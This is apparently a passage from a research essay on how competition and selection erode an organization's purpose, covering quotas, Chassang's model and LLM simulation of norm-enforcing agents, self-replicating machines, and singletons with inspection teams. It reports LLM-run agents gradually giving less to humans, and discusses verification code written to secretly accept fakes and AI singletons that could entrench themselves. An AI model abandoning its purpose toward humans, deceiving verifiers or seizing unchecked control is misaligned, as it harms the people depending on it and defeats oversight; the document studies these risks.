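The foundation could set a quota that limits any new structure to 2 percent of its offices until the oldest example has run for ten years. This would restrict any harm to at most 20 offices instead of 506, without requiring anyone to predict what the harm will be. The length of the wait is still a guess, however. If the foundation lifted the quota after five years, the contract template would still reach about 40 percent of offices by the tenth year.

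A tax on expansion would take away some of the growth of offices that use a new structure. Bostrom, writing about taxes set by a world authority, prefers them to bans because a taxed practice can continue wherever it brings the greatest return. For an untested structure, a quota looks safer, because how well a tax works depends on how accurately headquarters estimates the structure's advantage. If headquarters thinks the contracts raise output by half and taxes away that much, contract offices will still grow a third faster than the others.

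**Deliberate diversity.** The foundation could reserve a fifth of its 1,000 offices for structures other than the contract template, whatever their output. Even if the template took over the remaining 800, after ten years 200 offices would still be working in the villages. The foundation could learn from comparing the two groups, and it would still have staff who know how to run a village clinic. The reserved share has to be fixed, because otherwise variety only widens the range of structures that selection acts on.

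Of these, the quota and the reserved share handle the hard case best, because neither depends on anyone foreseeing the problem. Both are weaker against practices that spread by text. An office can read about the contracts in the shared manual and sign some of its own without creating a new office for headquarters to count. The foundation could admit only approved entries to the manual and log which offices used them. Chassang similarly recommends tracing the files that misbehaving agents wrote or opened and making those files unavailable to others. With such a log, headquarters could withdraw the contract instructions from every office in a day, although it would still be bound by contracts the offices had already signed.

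### What slower copying costs

All these limits also slow the spread of good structures, because nobody knows yet which ones are good. Suppose each of the 1,000 offices normally cures 1,000 people a year and the contracts turn out to be harmless. Limiting the contracts to 20 offices for ten years, instead of adopting them everywhere at once, would mean giving up 1,000 extra cures a year in each of the other 980 offices. That is 9.8 million cures in total, an enormous loss for a foundation that exists to cure people.

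Whether it is worth paying depends on how likely the harm is and how hard it would be to reverse. Adopting the contracts everywhere at once brings in ten extra years' worth of normal output before any harm appears. If the harm would cost H years' worth and has probability *p*, waiting is better when

*p*H > 10.

If the foundation would need a long time to rebuild its village clinics, so that H is 40, waiting is worthwhile once the chance of harm is above 25 percent. If H is less than 10, waiting is never worthwhile, however likely the harm. A foundation should therefore save its long trials and tight quotas for structures that are hard to undo, such as ones that create debts or dependence on outsiders, and let offices copy easily reversed ones, such as a better appointment system, right away.

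Limits on shared text have a similar drawback. Freitas and Merkle conclude that self-copying machines become less safe as they gather information from more sources, pass more of it to their offspring, or exchange it with machines of other kinds. But an office needs these same abilities to learn about a better vaccine from its neighbor. If the foundation sealed its offices off from each other, town methods could not spread between them, but each of the thousand offices would have to discover everything for itself.

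The foundation's limits also put it at a competitive disadvantage, since they don't bind anybody else. Jacobstein warns that overly strict rules on nanotechnology could hurt only the nations that follow them, and that others would ignore them. A rival could sign the same contracts in all its offices at once and cure twice as many people per office for ten years. Donors would see those results long before the first contract came up for renewal.

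## Refusing to deal with organizations that deviate

The foundation can't impose its quotas on a rival, but it may control something the rival needs. Suppose some organizations in the region run clinics and others make the medicine, and neither can treat patients without the other. Medicine makers that care about the villages could supply only clinics that serve the villages. Many makers would have to refuse the other clinics, but each could do so separately, without a central authority. Economists have studied similar arrangements among countries, such as climate clubs, which use access to trade to hold members to their promises on emissions.

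Chassang examines whether such refusals could work among artificial agents. In his model, agents give part of their output to humans even though doing so slows their growth and no human is in charge.

### The farming game

Half the farms in the model grow barley and half grow hops, and making beer takes both. Each farm has a constitution, which here means a list of principles that guide all its decisions. Every round has four steps:

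1. Each farm plants a seed and harvests its crop.
2. Chance pairs each barley farm with a hops farm. Each reads the other's constitution and decides whether to trade. If both agree, both get beer, and if either refuses, neither does.
3. Each farm gives a share *s* of its beer to humans and invests the rest in expansion.
4. Some farms die. The others compete for the vacant places, with chances proportional to what they invested, and each new farm gets the constitution of the farm that won it.

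For a very large population, the replicator equation describes how the mix of constitutions changes:

d*μ*(*x*)/d*t* = *μ*(*x*) (*f*(*x*) − F)/F.

Here *x* is a type of constitution, *μ*(*x*) is the fraction of farms that have it, and the left side is the rate at which that fraction changes. The type's fitness, *f*(*x*), is the expected amount of beer that one of its farms invests. If a successful trade gives each farm one unit of beer, this is (1 − *s*) times the chance of meeting a partner with whom it will trade. *F* is the average fitness of all farms. One unit of time is how long it takes for as many farms to die as there are in the population.

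Suppose half the farms give away half their beer, the other half give nothing, and everyone trades. The givers have a fitness of 0.5 and the others have a fitness of 1, so the average fitness F is 0.75. The givers' fraction then changes at a rate of 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.75)/0.75, a loss of about 17 percentage points per unit of time.

### Why chains of enforcement unravel

Farms that give but trade with anybody, which Chassang calls altruists, therefore lose to selfish farms. Givers could become enforcers and refuse selfish partners, but they would lose trades, so altruists would do better than enforcers whenever selfish farms are around. The enforcers could respond by refusing altruists too, then anyone who fails to refuse altruists, and so on.

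Chassang proves that no finite chain of such rules is stable. Nobody checks whether a farm follows the highest rule, because that would take a rule one level higher. A farm that drops the highest rule loses no partners and may gain some, so it grows at least as fast as the farms that keep it. Once that rule is gone, nobody checks whether farms follow the one below it. The rules can disappear one by one in this way, from the top down, until farms can stop giving without losing partners. A population of selfish farms, however, is stable, because a lone giver grows more slowly than its neighbors and a lone enforcer has nobody to trade with.

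The proof shows only that the population won't reliably recover from a small change, not that it will soon collapse. While every farm still gives and enforces, a farm gains nothing by dropping the highest rule, because there is nobody to refuse. The unraveling therefore starts by chance, and selection drives it only once some farms have begun to deviate.

### A rule that includes itself

The last rule in the chain needs no further rule to protect it if it refers to itself. Chassang's norm enforcers give, and they trade only with farms that give and have this same trading rule. A farm that weakens any part of its constitution, including the trading rule itself, breaks the rule.

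Suppose a fraction *ε* of the farms deviates. The norm enforcers still find acceptable partners with probability 1 − *ε*, so each can expect to invest (1 − *s*)(1 − *ε*). The deviants can trade only with each other and invest at most *ε*. The enforcers therefore grow faster as long as

*ε* < (1 − *s*)/(2 − *s*).

If they give away half their beer, they recover whenever fewer than a third of the farms deviate.

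That result concerns one disturbance in a very large population. Chassang also models a finite population of N farms in which chance replaces one farm at a time and deviants keep appearing. Farms very occasionally switch between norm enforcement and selfishness, and a switch is equally likely in either direction. Because switches are so rare, the farms are nearly always all of one type, and what matters in the long run is how easily a single newcomer can take over. A selfish newcomer takes over a population of enforcers with probability 1/(2 − *s*)ᴺ⁻¹. An enforcer takes over a selfish population with probability (1 − *s*)ᴺ⁻¹/(2 − *s*)ᴺ⁻¹. The norm enforcers' long-run share is then

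(1 − *s*)ᴺ⁻¹ / (1 + (1 − *s*)ᴺ⁻¹),

which is at most (1 − *s*)ᴺ⁻¹.

With ten farms and *s* = 0.5, the selfish newcomer succeeds 2.6 percent of the time and the enforcer about once in 20,000 attempts, which is 512 times less often. The enforcers' long-run share is 1/513, or about 0.2 percent. They do badly because giving slows their growth. They need more than two-thirds of the farms to grow faster than selfish ones, while selfish farms need just over a third to grow faster than enforcers.

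The formula describes where the population spends its time in the long run, which can be very far off. With 100 farms, the enforcers' long-run share is practically zero, but a single selfish newcomer among 99 enforcers has only about 4 chances in a billion billion of taking over. If deviations were as rare as the formula assumes, a large community of norm enforcers could last longer than any period its founders cared about. The danger is much greater when many farms deviate at about the same time.

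### Enforcers that relax when outnumbered

Norm enforcers that have become a minority keep giving and keep refusing most of their possible partners, which makes them shrink even faster. Chassang proposes that they should relax instead. His "pragmatic norm enforcers", or conditional enforcers, adjust their conduct to their own share of the population. If their full gift is half their beer, they could follow this schedule:

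- Below half of the population, they trade with anyone and give nothing, so they grow exactly as fast as selfish farms.
- Between half and two-thirds, they trade only with each other but still give nothing. They are at least as numerous as the selfish farms, so they find partners at least as often.
- Above two-thirds, they begin to give, and they give the full half once their majority is large enough.

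Conditional enforcers never grow more slowly than selfish farms if they start refusing outsiders no earlier than at half of the population, and start giving no earlier than the point where they start refusing or 1/(2 − *s*), whichever is higher. A conditional enforcer is therefore at least as likely to take over a selfish population as a selfish farm is to take over a population of conditional enforcers. Chassang proves that the enforcers' long-run share is at least half for any number of farms. It can be much higher. With ten farms, if the enforcers give the full half as soon as they hold 70 percent of the population, his formula puts their long-run share at 94 percent.

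Two assumptions make this look better than it is. The first is that farms rediscover a lost principle as often as they lose it, which Chassang himself calls optimistic, because there are many more ways to weaken a principle than to rediscover it. The second is that the long-run share allows a great deal of time for enforcers to become common by luck. While they are less than half of the population, both types grow equally fast, so the enforcers' share rises only by chance. If one conditional enforcer starts among 99 selfish farms, its type has a 2 percent chance of ever reaching half.

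### The simulation

To see whether the theory holds for agents that interpret written principles, Chassang had OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna make the decisions for 100 farms over 100 rounds, with 40 farms dying each round. He ran the simulation ten times with each of four starting constitutions.

Altruists, simple enforcers and norm enforcers all had a principle of returning at least half their beer to humans. Simple enforcers also rejected partners that didn't commit to returning at least 40 percent. Norm enforcers did too, and they also rejected partners that weren't selective in the same way. Conditional enforcers returned half if their partner was committed to giving and 30 percent otherwise. They also learned what share all farms together had returned in the previous round, and when that share was below 40 percent, they required only that a partner return something.

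| Starting constitution | Alignment share (part of all beer that went to humans) | Units of beer to humans | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9% | 2,371 | 99.1% |
| Simple enforcer | 21.6% | 3,412 | 91.8% |
| Norm enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 76.3% |
| Conditional enforcer | 33.0% | 4,334 | 76.5% |

The most important finding is that the alignment share fell over time under every constitution, which these results for all 100 rounds don't show. For altruists, simple enforcers and norm enforcers, the share averaged about 6 percent in the last 20 rounds. For conditional enforcers, it stayed higher than for the others throughout but also fell. Enforcement therefore delayed the loss of the purpose but did not prevent it.

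Norm enforcers gave a larger share than simple enforcers but not significantly more beer, because their refusals left less beer to share. Conditional enforcers had about as many failed trades as norm enforcers but still gave 25 percent more beer. Chassang thinks they were selective at better moments, when being selective did not undermine their own growth. With ten runs each, that difference is barely significant by the usual standard. Both the difference and the decline appeared again in ten runs with another model, Qwen3-8B.

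Farms also kept refusing trades for longer than they kept giving to humans. At the end of the simulation, they still turned down a significant share of trades although they gave humans very little. They had kept a routine that sacrificed trades after losing most of the purpose it was meant to protect, which is an example of organizational drift.

### Drifting rules and fixed goals

The farms' constitutions changed for a reason that wouldn't apply to agents with stable goals. In every round, each farm had a 25 percent chance that the language model would rewrite one of the ten slots in its constitution from scratch, using only the results of that round. So the principle about giving had a 2.5 percent chance of disappearing each round. Even if giving had carried no disadvantage, only about 8 percent of lineages would have kept the original principle for 100 rounds. The regular revisions after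 each round could also weaken the principle.

Much of the decline may therefore come from rewriting rather than selection. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) addresses this problem with a neutral condition, in which agents change without selection. Chassang reports no such comparison. The differences between his four constitutions are better evidence that enforcement works, since all four were rewritten at the same rate. But more than one principle in the enforcers' constitutions mentioned giving, which may have helped the model retain it.

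The model is still useful for agents whose goals don't change, if a farm's constitution stands for an organization's structure. The foundation's town offices grew faster for much the same reason that selfish farms do. But organizations whose members have stable goals would differ from the farms in two ways.

An organization's members can notice drift and repair it, so an organization that has strayed may come back much more often than one of Chassang's farms does. Even so, in the example with ten farms, organizations would have to return to their purpose 512 times as often as they left it before unconditional norm enforcers prevailed half the time in the long run.

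Chassang's farms follow their principles without planning for later rounds, so a refusal works only by slowing a deviant's growth. The members, however, can plan ahead. An agent that does so can foresee losing partners if it abandons the purpose, and it might keep to the purpose for that reason. This threat works well against a deliberate decision to leave but does little against drift like the foundation's, which no member chose and none had noticed.

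### What partners can see

All of this assumes that farms can read each other's constitutions. Open-source game theory studies what this kind of transparency makes possible. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) explains that players can sustain cooperation even in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other no matter what the other does, if they submit programs that read each other, or bylaws or constitutions that work the same way. The classical theory assumes that every program receives its opponent's exact text.

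A medicine maker that read only the foundation's charter would have kept supplying the foundation after the last village clinic closed. Partners need to know whether a constitution actually governs an organization's decisions, and Chassang acknowledges that this may be hard to verify without exposing trade secrets. He suggests that agents could instead base their refusals on each other's observed choices, although those choices are imperfect evidence.

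Ely and Szentes (2024) show in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* that a small imperfection can cause a lot of trouble. In their model, firms buy machines that build copies of themselves before making goods for people, and each machine's software determines how many copies it builds. An efficient machine builds one copy, enough to replace itself. People still decide how much electricity each machine gets.

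If buyers can read the software, prices can keep the efficient arrangement stable. Machines that build too many copies sell for nothing, so firms give them less electricity and they don't spread. If buyers see only a noisy signal of how many copies the seller's machine built, the only stable outcome is that machines build only machines and people get no goods. Ely and Szentes prove this holds however precise the signal is, so long as it isn't perfect.

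Very small deviations are too hard to detect. Suppose the signal can be wrong by at most 0.1 in either direction, with large errors steadily rarer than small ones. Buyers can be sure something is wrong only if the signal exceeds 1.1, which never happens with an efficient machine. The signal from a machine that builds 1.1 copies exceeds 1.1 half the time. If buyers scrap all its copies whenever that happens, the machine leaves only 0.55 successors on average and dies out. The signal from a machine that builds 1.01 copies exceeds 1.1 only 0.5 percent of the time. That machine leaves 1.01 × 0.995, or about 1.005, successors on average and slowly displaces the efficient machines.

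The result depends on buyers who judge each machine by one signal and accept any machine whose signal could have come from an efficient one. Organizations that deal with each other for years could average many signals, and even a 1 percent deviation would eventually show up. So the model gives enforcers a good reason to worry about small deviations, but it doesn't prove that mutual enforcement must fail when partners see imperfectly. Chassang's simulated enforcers left room for a small deviation even though they could see everything. They aimed to return at least half their beer but accepted partners committed to only 40 percent. A farm that returned 40 percent could invest 60 units out of every 100 instead of 50, a 20 percent advantage, without any of its partners objecting.

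Refusal also doesn't work against an organization that doesn't need partners. A rival of the foundation that buys its own medicine factory can ignore every other medicine maker. Chassang accepts that his approach cannot work once production is heavily concentrated and integrated. Deviants can also supply each other, so each refusal harms them less as their numbers grow.

### Is a suspended purpose already lost?

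Conditional enforcers stop giving when too few others are giving. One could object that an organization that drops its purpose when it becomes burdensome never really had it. Chassang replies that a principle can survive being conditional, and that organizations that insist on keeping it under all conditions may disappear, and the principle with them. The objection also misdescribes the rule. Giving slows a farm's growth in every round, so a farm that stopped whenever giving was a burden would never give anything.

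People who enforce norms seem to do something similar. In a 2003 model by Robert Boyd and three colleagues, which Chassang compares with his own, a punisher loses something by punishing free riders, but groups with punishers cooperate more and outgrow other groups. His farms can't rely on this, because beer that goes to humans doesn't help any group of farms to grow. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010), in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, made punishment conditional. Members of a group of 18 first give something up to signal that they are willing to punish, and they punish only if enough others signal too. When punishers are rare, they lose no more than what they gave up to signal. When there are many, each loses much less, because a free rider is easier to punish together.

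In this model, when group members are slightly related and cooperation produces four times what the cooperator gives up, punishers can spread from very small numbers as long as each waits for no more than three others to join. Requiring at least four punishers in the group of 18 achieves about two-thirds of the gains that stricter thresholds could bring. So waiting for allies can be part of keeping a norm. But these punishers have a reason to resume because they share in the benefits of cooperation, whereas Chassang's farms get nothing back for what they give.

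This difference leads to a better objection to conditional enforcement. While giving is suspended, nothing protects the rule that requires farms to resume it. As long as conditional enforcers make up less than half of the population, a farm that deletes this rule trades and grows exactly like one that keeps it. If constitutions can be rewritten during that time, the rule will gradually vanish, and the purpose will be lost without any further pressure from selfish farms.

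Goal-stable agents have an advantage here because they will still intend to resume after years of inaction, but their final goal doesn't protect their organization's structure from changing in the meantime. If the foundation spends ten years in the towns waiting for allies, it will have built up leases, routines and patients there, and the villagers who fell ill during those years will have gone without treatment. It would be wise to decide beforehand what evidence will end the suspension and to have someone else collect it, since a town office could always report that the foundation was still outnumbered.

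Partners also need a way to tell an organization that is waiting from one that has given up. Boyd and colleagues consider liars, who signal that they will punish and then don't, and find that signaling must require enough sacrifice to make lying unprofitable. The foundation could signal this way by keeping a few village clinics open during the suspension, much as the simulated conditional enforcers kept returning 30 percent of their beer to humans when a partner made no commitment. But each open clinic slows the foundation's growth, and Chassang's guarantee of half the long run covers only enforcers that never grow more slowly than their selfish rivals.

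## Central coordination and the singleton

The foundation could stop worrying about rivals if a single authority made everyone follow the same rules. Some writers think only such an authority could keep competition from deciding what organizations become. But the authority would be very hard to correct if it went wrong.

### What counts as a singleton

The foundation's headquarters coordinates a thousand offices. It can cap the spread of a template or move money to the villages, but a rival foundation can ignore its orders. A singleton has no such rivals. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, internal or external, and effectively control major features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory. By this definition, even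 a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

A singleton could be a world government (a democratic republic or a dictatorship), a stable alliance of leading powers, or a superintelligent machine that nobody was strong enough to threaten. It might not have a central office. If all advanced agents came to hold the same values, Bostrom would count them as one agency. He would also count a moral code that requires its followers to favor each other, if everyone adopted it and it coordinated their actions. Once enough agents followed such a code and could check on each other, the rest would have a selfish reason to join. Chassang's norm enforcers follow a rule of this kind, and their decline in his simulation suggests a code would be one of the harder forms of singleton to maintain.

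All forms of singleton can solve global coordination problems, but they may have little else in common. A singleton could contain agents with very different goals, as a liberal democracy does, and it could limit itself to a few tasks, such as preventing war. Evidence about empires and large bureaucracies therefore counts against some singletons more than others.

### Why control within one's borders is not enough

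Bostrom's 2004 paper on human evolution contains the main argument that only a singleton would do. He was worried about minds that give up consciousness, play or friendship because minds without them compete better. Applied to organizations, the argument goes like this:

1. Competition favors some structures that don't serve the founding purpose.
2. A power can change this within its own borders by controlling which structures grow.
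3. Doing so makes it less productive than it could be, unless the structures it favors also happen to be the most productive ones.
4. Rival powers that care only about productivity therefore grow faster.
5. In the long run, the more careful power becomes marginal, dies out or gives up its policy. Selection has returned at a higher level, between powers instead of within them.
6. A singleton has no outside rivals, so there is no higher level at which selection could return.

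Suppose two foundations start with the same number of offices. One pays for surveys, inspections and quotas and grows 3 percent a year. The other has none of these and grows 5 percent a year. The first foundation has 28 percent of their combined offices after 50 years and 13 percent after 100, although none of its offices has drifted. Bostrom adds that the damage can come sooner, because a power that expects to lose the competition may drop its policy before it does.

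The weakest step is from slower growth to failure. After a century of 3 percent growth, the careful foundation is 19 times its original size, and a smaller share of the total need not hurt its patients. Bostrom recognizes this and distinguishes losing resources to a competitor from becoming a smaller part of the whole, but he considers both disastrous because the competitor uses up resources that could have served something better. Whether the founders should agree depends on their goal. An agent that only wanted to keep its own clinics open could accept a shrinking share, but the foundation's agents want fewer sick people in the whole region, so they have to care what the other 87 percent of the offices are doing.

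### Taxes, subsidies and bans

A singleton can change which structures succeed without banning the others. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, software minds rent specialized modules for arithmetic, then for language, then for decisions about their own lives, until nobody conscious is left. Because the modules are productive, Bostrom would rather tax them than ban them. He would set the tax high enough for minds that stay whole to keep thriving, and he would also subsidize those minds. He would ban only the most dangerous types of agent.

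The same method would work on the two templates. Suppose there are equal numbers of town and village organizations, and each town organization leaves 1.05 successors per round while each village organization leaves 1. If the authority takes enough resources to produce 0.025 of a successor from each town organization and gives them to a village organization, both types leave 1.025 and the mix stays the same. Bostrom points out that many competitors are harmless or even very useful, so the authority needs to restrain only those that would take over the places the valued type depends on. For example, town clinics cure people, and they could continue as long as the villages kept their own.

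Bostrom gives three reasons why agents who value village clinics might not pay for them. Stronger competitors may rob them, their values may change over time, and each may leave the expense to somebody else. Agents with a stable, shared goal mostly avoid the last two problems, though they can still be robbed. An agent that counts every cure equally gains nothing by letting another agent pay if the result is fewer cures.

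The tax works only if the authority can tell a faithful structure from an unfaithful one. If it measured faithfulness badly, for example by patient counts, it would subsidize the wrong clinics throughout the world, and no independent foundation would be left to show what a better measure could achieve.

### Inspectors from rival lineages

Powers that distrust each other can't just agree to have a singleton, because each would suspect the others of cheating. Shulman proposes a way for them to check. He imagines two states, each with a government made up of copies from a single lineage of emulations, that want to restrict a dangerous technology:

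1. The states form inspection teams that include copies from both lineages.
2. Each team runs inside an open-source program that protects its members from tampering. Both sides can read the program's code, and all members of the team can examine what its sensors pick up.
3. The team moves into each state's territory, where it observes and tests everyone for violations of the treaty.
4. Every member has its own way of alerting the outside world, so neither lineage can suppress an alarm.
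5. Messages from the team are public, and they are short so that nobody can hide a code in them.
6. The states regularly return the team to its saved state, which erases any secrets it has learned. A state can then admit inspectors without fearing that the other will use their knowledge to attack it.

More lineages could join on the same terms. Shulman thinks that if enough did, the network of teams could grow into a singleton. No power would have to trust a foreign lineage, because each would have its own copies on every team.

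The foundation and its rival could use such teams to check that both kept their village clinics open. The mixed membership would also help with shared blind spots, since either lineage could report problems the other had missed. But the teams would look only for treaty violations, and clinics that hardly ever opened could comply with a treaty as easily as they could with an entrenched rule.

Everything also depends on the program that contains the inspectors. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest that shows how a shared program can deceive people who have read it. Contestants wrote software to verify compliance with a nuclear disarmament treaty. The software was supposed to compare an object with a real warhead and answer only yes or no. The code had to look correct to expert judges but secretly accept fakes, so that a country could get credit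 for dismantling warheads it still had. The winning program changed how many bytes of data it analyzed, which let an object with very little fissile material pass. A language that allows formal proofs might have stopped this particular trick, but the parties could still misunderstand what they had proved.

*AGI and Lock-in* suggests another way to make a compromise binding. Powers with different values could jointly design AI systems whose goal is to uphold the compromise, then give those systems enough military force to do so. The powers would not have to trust each other's future intentions, but they would have to be sure that the systems had the intended goal. Assadi doubts that this will be easy if advanced AI systems resemble present neural networks, because their own code may be about as opaque to them as our brains are to us.

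A singleton could also come out of a conflict. Bostrom argues that the less efficient side might survive a long struggle, though less efficient plants and animals often die out, because advanced agents may be able to commit themselves permanently and verifiably to an alliance. Less efficient agents could sell their support while the outcome was still open, and if they picked the winning side, their allies could not abandon them afterwards. The victorious alliance would in effect be a singleton, but Bostrom would much prefer to create one by agreement and avoid the war.

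### Other ways to stop competition from deciding

Bostrom's claim that only a singleton can control evolution is a little too strong. Assadi considers what could prevent an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Assadi names three conditions that might let people choose instead:

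- A world government could forbid practices that are competitive but harmful.
- Strong multilateral coordination could let separate powers restrain themselves together. Fishers in Alanya, Turkey, did this in the 1970s on a small scale. They limited the number of licenses, divided the water into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day, and they enforced the system themselves.
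- A strong defensive advantage could let a group ignore its competitors. Farmers displaced hunter-gatherers on most good land but couldn't reach some remote islands, including perhaps the Andamans.

Multilateral coordination that covers everyone and lasts may amount to a singleton in Bostrom's broad sense. Defensive advantage is an exception to his argument because it lets an agent grow more slowly than others without being defeated. A foundation with a large endowment and its own medicine factory could keep its village clinics open for as long as it liked, however quickly others grew, though it would have little influence over the rest of the region.

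If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three conditions fail, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no defensive advantage, given neither).

Someone who put these at 50, 60 and 70 percent would have to accept at least a 21 percent chance. Assadi concludes that dismissing the possibility requires quite confident beliefs about the future. How confident is debatable, since a 22 percent probability of failure at each stage would bring the product down to about 1 percent. But the stages are probably related. A world too suspicious to form a government would probably find treaties difficult too, so the later probabilities of failure should be higher than they look in isolation.

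The product is only a minimum, because each condition makes choice possible but does not guarantee it. A world government can break up. Assadi notes that even one that ruled for a million years would last for only a tiny fraction of the time that Earth can support life. If that time is a billion years, a million years is a tenth of a percent of it.

### Does shared purpose scale?

In his reply to Shulman on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson disputes the idea that copies with the same values could coordinate the whole world. He observes that successful systems in both biology and human organizations enforce shared values mostly on small scales. The parts of one brain have more in common than the members of a species, and a firm is more united than a nation. He suspects this is because shared values are hard to maintain when the parts of a large system adapt to different conditions. Shared values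 may also help coordination less than people suppose, since agents with identical values can still coordinate badly. Even if emulations made sharing values more worthwhile, he would expect somewhat larger organizations, not a single one covering the world.

Goal-stable agents avoid much of the effort, because nobody has to keep finding and removing differences in their final goals, but they still face the coordination problem. The clinic and the supply depot that were both stuck in town, for example, had exactly the same goal. Assadi likewise says that a group with a common goal has no collective action problem in the strict sense but may still fail to share information or supervise its work. In Assadi's view, these failures could perhaps be bad enough to leave the future uncoordinated.

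Hanson thinks property rights, contracts and trade could secure most of the gains Shulman hopes for. An emulation could agree before its creation that its life will end when it can no longer pay for its hardware, and this would require much less than total devotion to a group. This is a good objection to building a singleton out of shared values, but a weaker one to singletons in general, since the inspection teams rely on mutual checks between lineages that don't share values. Contracts also don't address Bostrom's worry, because the faster-growing foundation could respect everybody's property, keep every promise and still end up with 87 percent of the offices.

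### Decay without rivals

In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson asks whether a world government would decay with age. Large software systems usually do. As programmers add features and adapt to new hardware, parts that were once separate come to depend on each other, and every change becomes difficult. Reorganizing the code helps for a while, but people nearly always end up replacing the system with a new one. Legal codes become tangled in a similar way, older firms grow more slowly than young ones, and empires rise and fall. But whole ecosystems and industries with many competing firms keep improving, because new members replace the old.

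A singleton can't rely on replacement from outside. Hanson asks what distinguishes systems that renew themselves from those that decay, and whether keeping a world government simple and modular would be enough to prevent decay. He doesn't claim that a singleton would decay just because nothing outside could replace it. His examples show a pattern but don't establish a single cause, and most involve human organizations or software that people maintained in a hurry.

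Preserving the agents' goal would not prevent this kind of decay. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson points out that firms, clubs and cities are roughly immortal but often change their values, and that software can last forever but rots. The foundation's agents could perfectly remember their purpose while using procedures that nobody fully understood any more.

A related argument is that slack, the freedom from having to compete, leads to random decay. There are many more ways to damage a working routine than to improve it, so unselected changes will mostly make it worse. Suppose that 1 percent of the foundation's working offices develop a serious fault each round. If faulty offices are copied as often as sound ones and nobody repairs them, only 37 percent of offices will be sound after 100 rounds. If faulty offices are instead copied 10 percent less often than sound ones, the share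 of sound offices will settle at 90 percent.

This is a benefit of competition, but it applies only to faults that slow an office's growth. A fault that made an office neglect the villages but grow faster would spread. A singleton could also get the benefit without rivals by letting its own offices compete under rules it had chosen and giving fewer copies to those that did badly. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately maintain different societies within it.

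Internal competition doesn't renew the headquarters that makes the rules, however, because nobody closes it when it becomes disorganized, as the foundation can do with an office. Goal-stable founders could periodically build a second headquarters from scratch, test it, and then move to it, much as programmers replace old software. They would have to schedule this well in advance, since a headquarters too disorganized to run the region might also be unable to plan its own replacement.

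### One basket, and perhaps a bad one

A singleton puts "all the eggs" in one basket, as Bostrom says. When one state among many fails, others may overtake it, its people can leave, and better ideas can reach it from abroad. A failed singleton has none of these remedies because there are no independent states outside it.

Suppose every government has a 10 percent chance of turning out badly. With one world government, there is a 10 percent chance that everybody lives under a bad one. With ten independent governments of equal size, an average of 10 percent of people live under a bad one, but the chance that all ten are bad is one in ten billion. Since the average is the same, whether ten governments are safer depends on what happens next. They are much safer if good governments reform bad ones, but may not be if bad ones grow faster and conquer the others. The ten also have to be independent,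 which they would not be if they were run by copies of one agent, because they would share its mistakes.

Several separate interpreters would protect a singleton against accidents and errors they don't share, but not against a goal that was bad to begin with. Shulman acknowledges that loyal copies able to enforce a liberal constitution could also enforce "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". Bostrom also warns that a singleton, while lowering some risks, would raise the risk of a permanent and oppressive global regime.

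Hanson had long worried that a world government might rot, destroy its own civilization or forbid the colonization of space. He didn't see these dangers as immediate, because present forms of government aren't competent enough to run a whole world and probably wouldn't last long if they tried. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he says he had overlooked the most worrying case, a competent government with the wrong goals. His example is a government run by futarchy, his proposal to let betting markets choose the policies most likely to achieve an agreed outcome. If that outcome was to preserve the government and please its residents, the government might be very good at stopping rivals while the population shrank comfortably toward extinction. Most of the safeguards, including resets, tests and entrenched rules, would make this worse by keeping the government committed to those goals.

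Hanson is also wary of milder plans, such as a central power that temporarily limits competition so people can reflect on their values. He thinks any body strong enough to do that could fix values permanently, and would do so much faster than competition would. The philosopher William MacAskill, whose book Hanson is reviewing, accepts that locking in some institutions to prevent a worse lock-in later is paradoxical. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) argues for a less drastic answer, which is to adapt existing liberal institutions to the far future instead of inventing radically new ones. But if those institutions belong to separate states, Bostrom's argument about selection between powers also applies to them.

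A singleton with very limited powers would reduce the danger. According to *AGI and Lock-in*, a dominant institution might need to control only extremely destructive capabilities and unauthorized travel to regions it doesn't yet govern, and it could prevent revolutions while still letting people change the system by voting. Agents worried about organizational drift would need a singleton with broader powers, since one that only prevents war can't tax the town template. But those powers would also let it do more damage if it had a bad goal or used a bad measure.

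### Could it last?

Distance makes a singleton harder to hold together. Orders take years to reach another star, and a distant colony that breaks away could become a rival. Bostrom proposes giving all colonists a fundamental desire to obey the singleton's basic laws, one of which requires them to pass this desire on to any successors they create. That law would also require stricter checks as technology improved, so that the probability of defection approached zero. The singleton could postpone wide colonization until it had the technology for this.

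A probability that approaches zero is not enough to make a singleton last forever, because small chances add up. Let *pₜ* be the chance of a fatal defection in period *t*, given that there has been none before. The chance of getting through every period up to T is the product of all the factors (1 − *pₜ*). If *pₜ* = 1/*t*, starting with the second period, this is

(1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/3) … (1 − 1/T) = 1/T,

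which shrinks to nothing. If *pₜ* = 1/*t*², it is

(1 − 1/2²)(1 − 1/3²) … (1 − 1/T²) = (T + 1)/(2T),

which never falls below one half.

| Chance of defection in period *t* | No defection through period 10 | Through period 1,000 | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/*t* | 10% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 1/*t*² | 55% | 50.05% | 50% |

Both sequences of defection probabilities approach zero, but only the second has a finite sum. As long as defection is never certain in any single period, the singleton has some chance of lasting forever if and only if the sum of the *pₜ* is finite. The checks therefore have to keep improving forever, and quickly enough to keep that sum finite.

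Growth makes this harder. If there are *t*² colonies in period *t* and each defects with probability 1/*t*², the singleton should expect one defection every period. To bring the expected number back down to 1/*t*², each colony's probability of defecting has to fall to 1/*t*⁴. Loyal neighbors may be able to stop a defector before it becomes a threat if their forces are close enough to arrive in time. Then only the defections they fail to contain matter.

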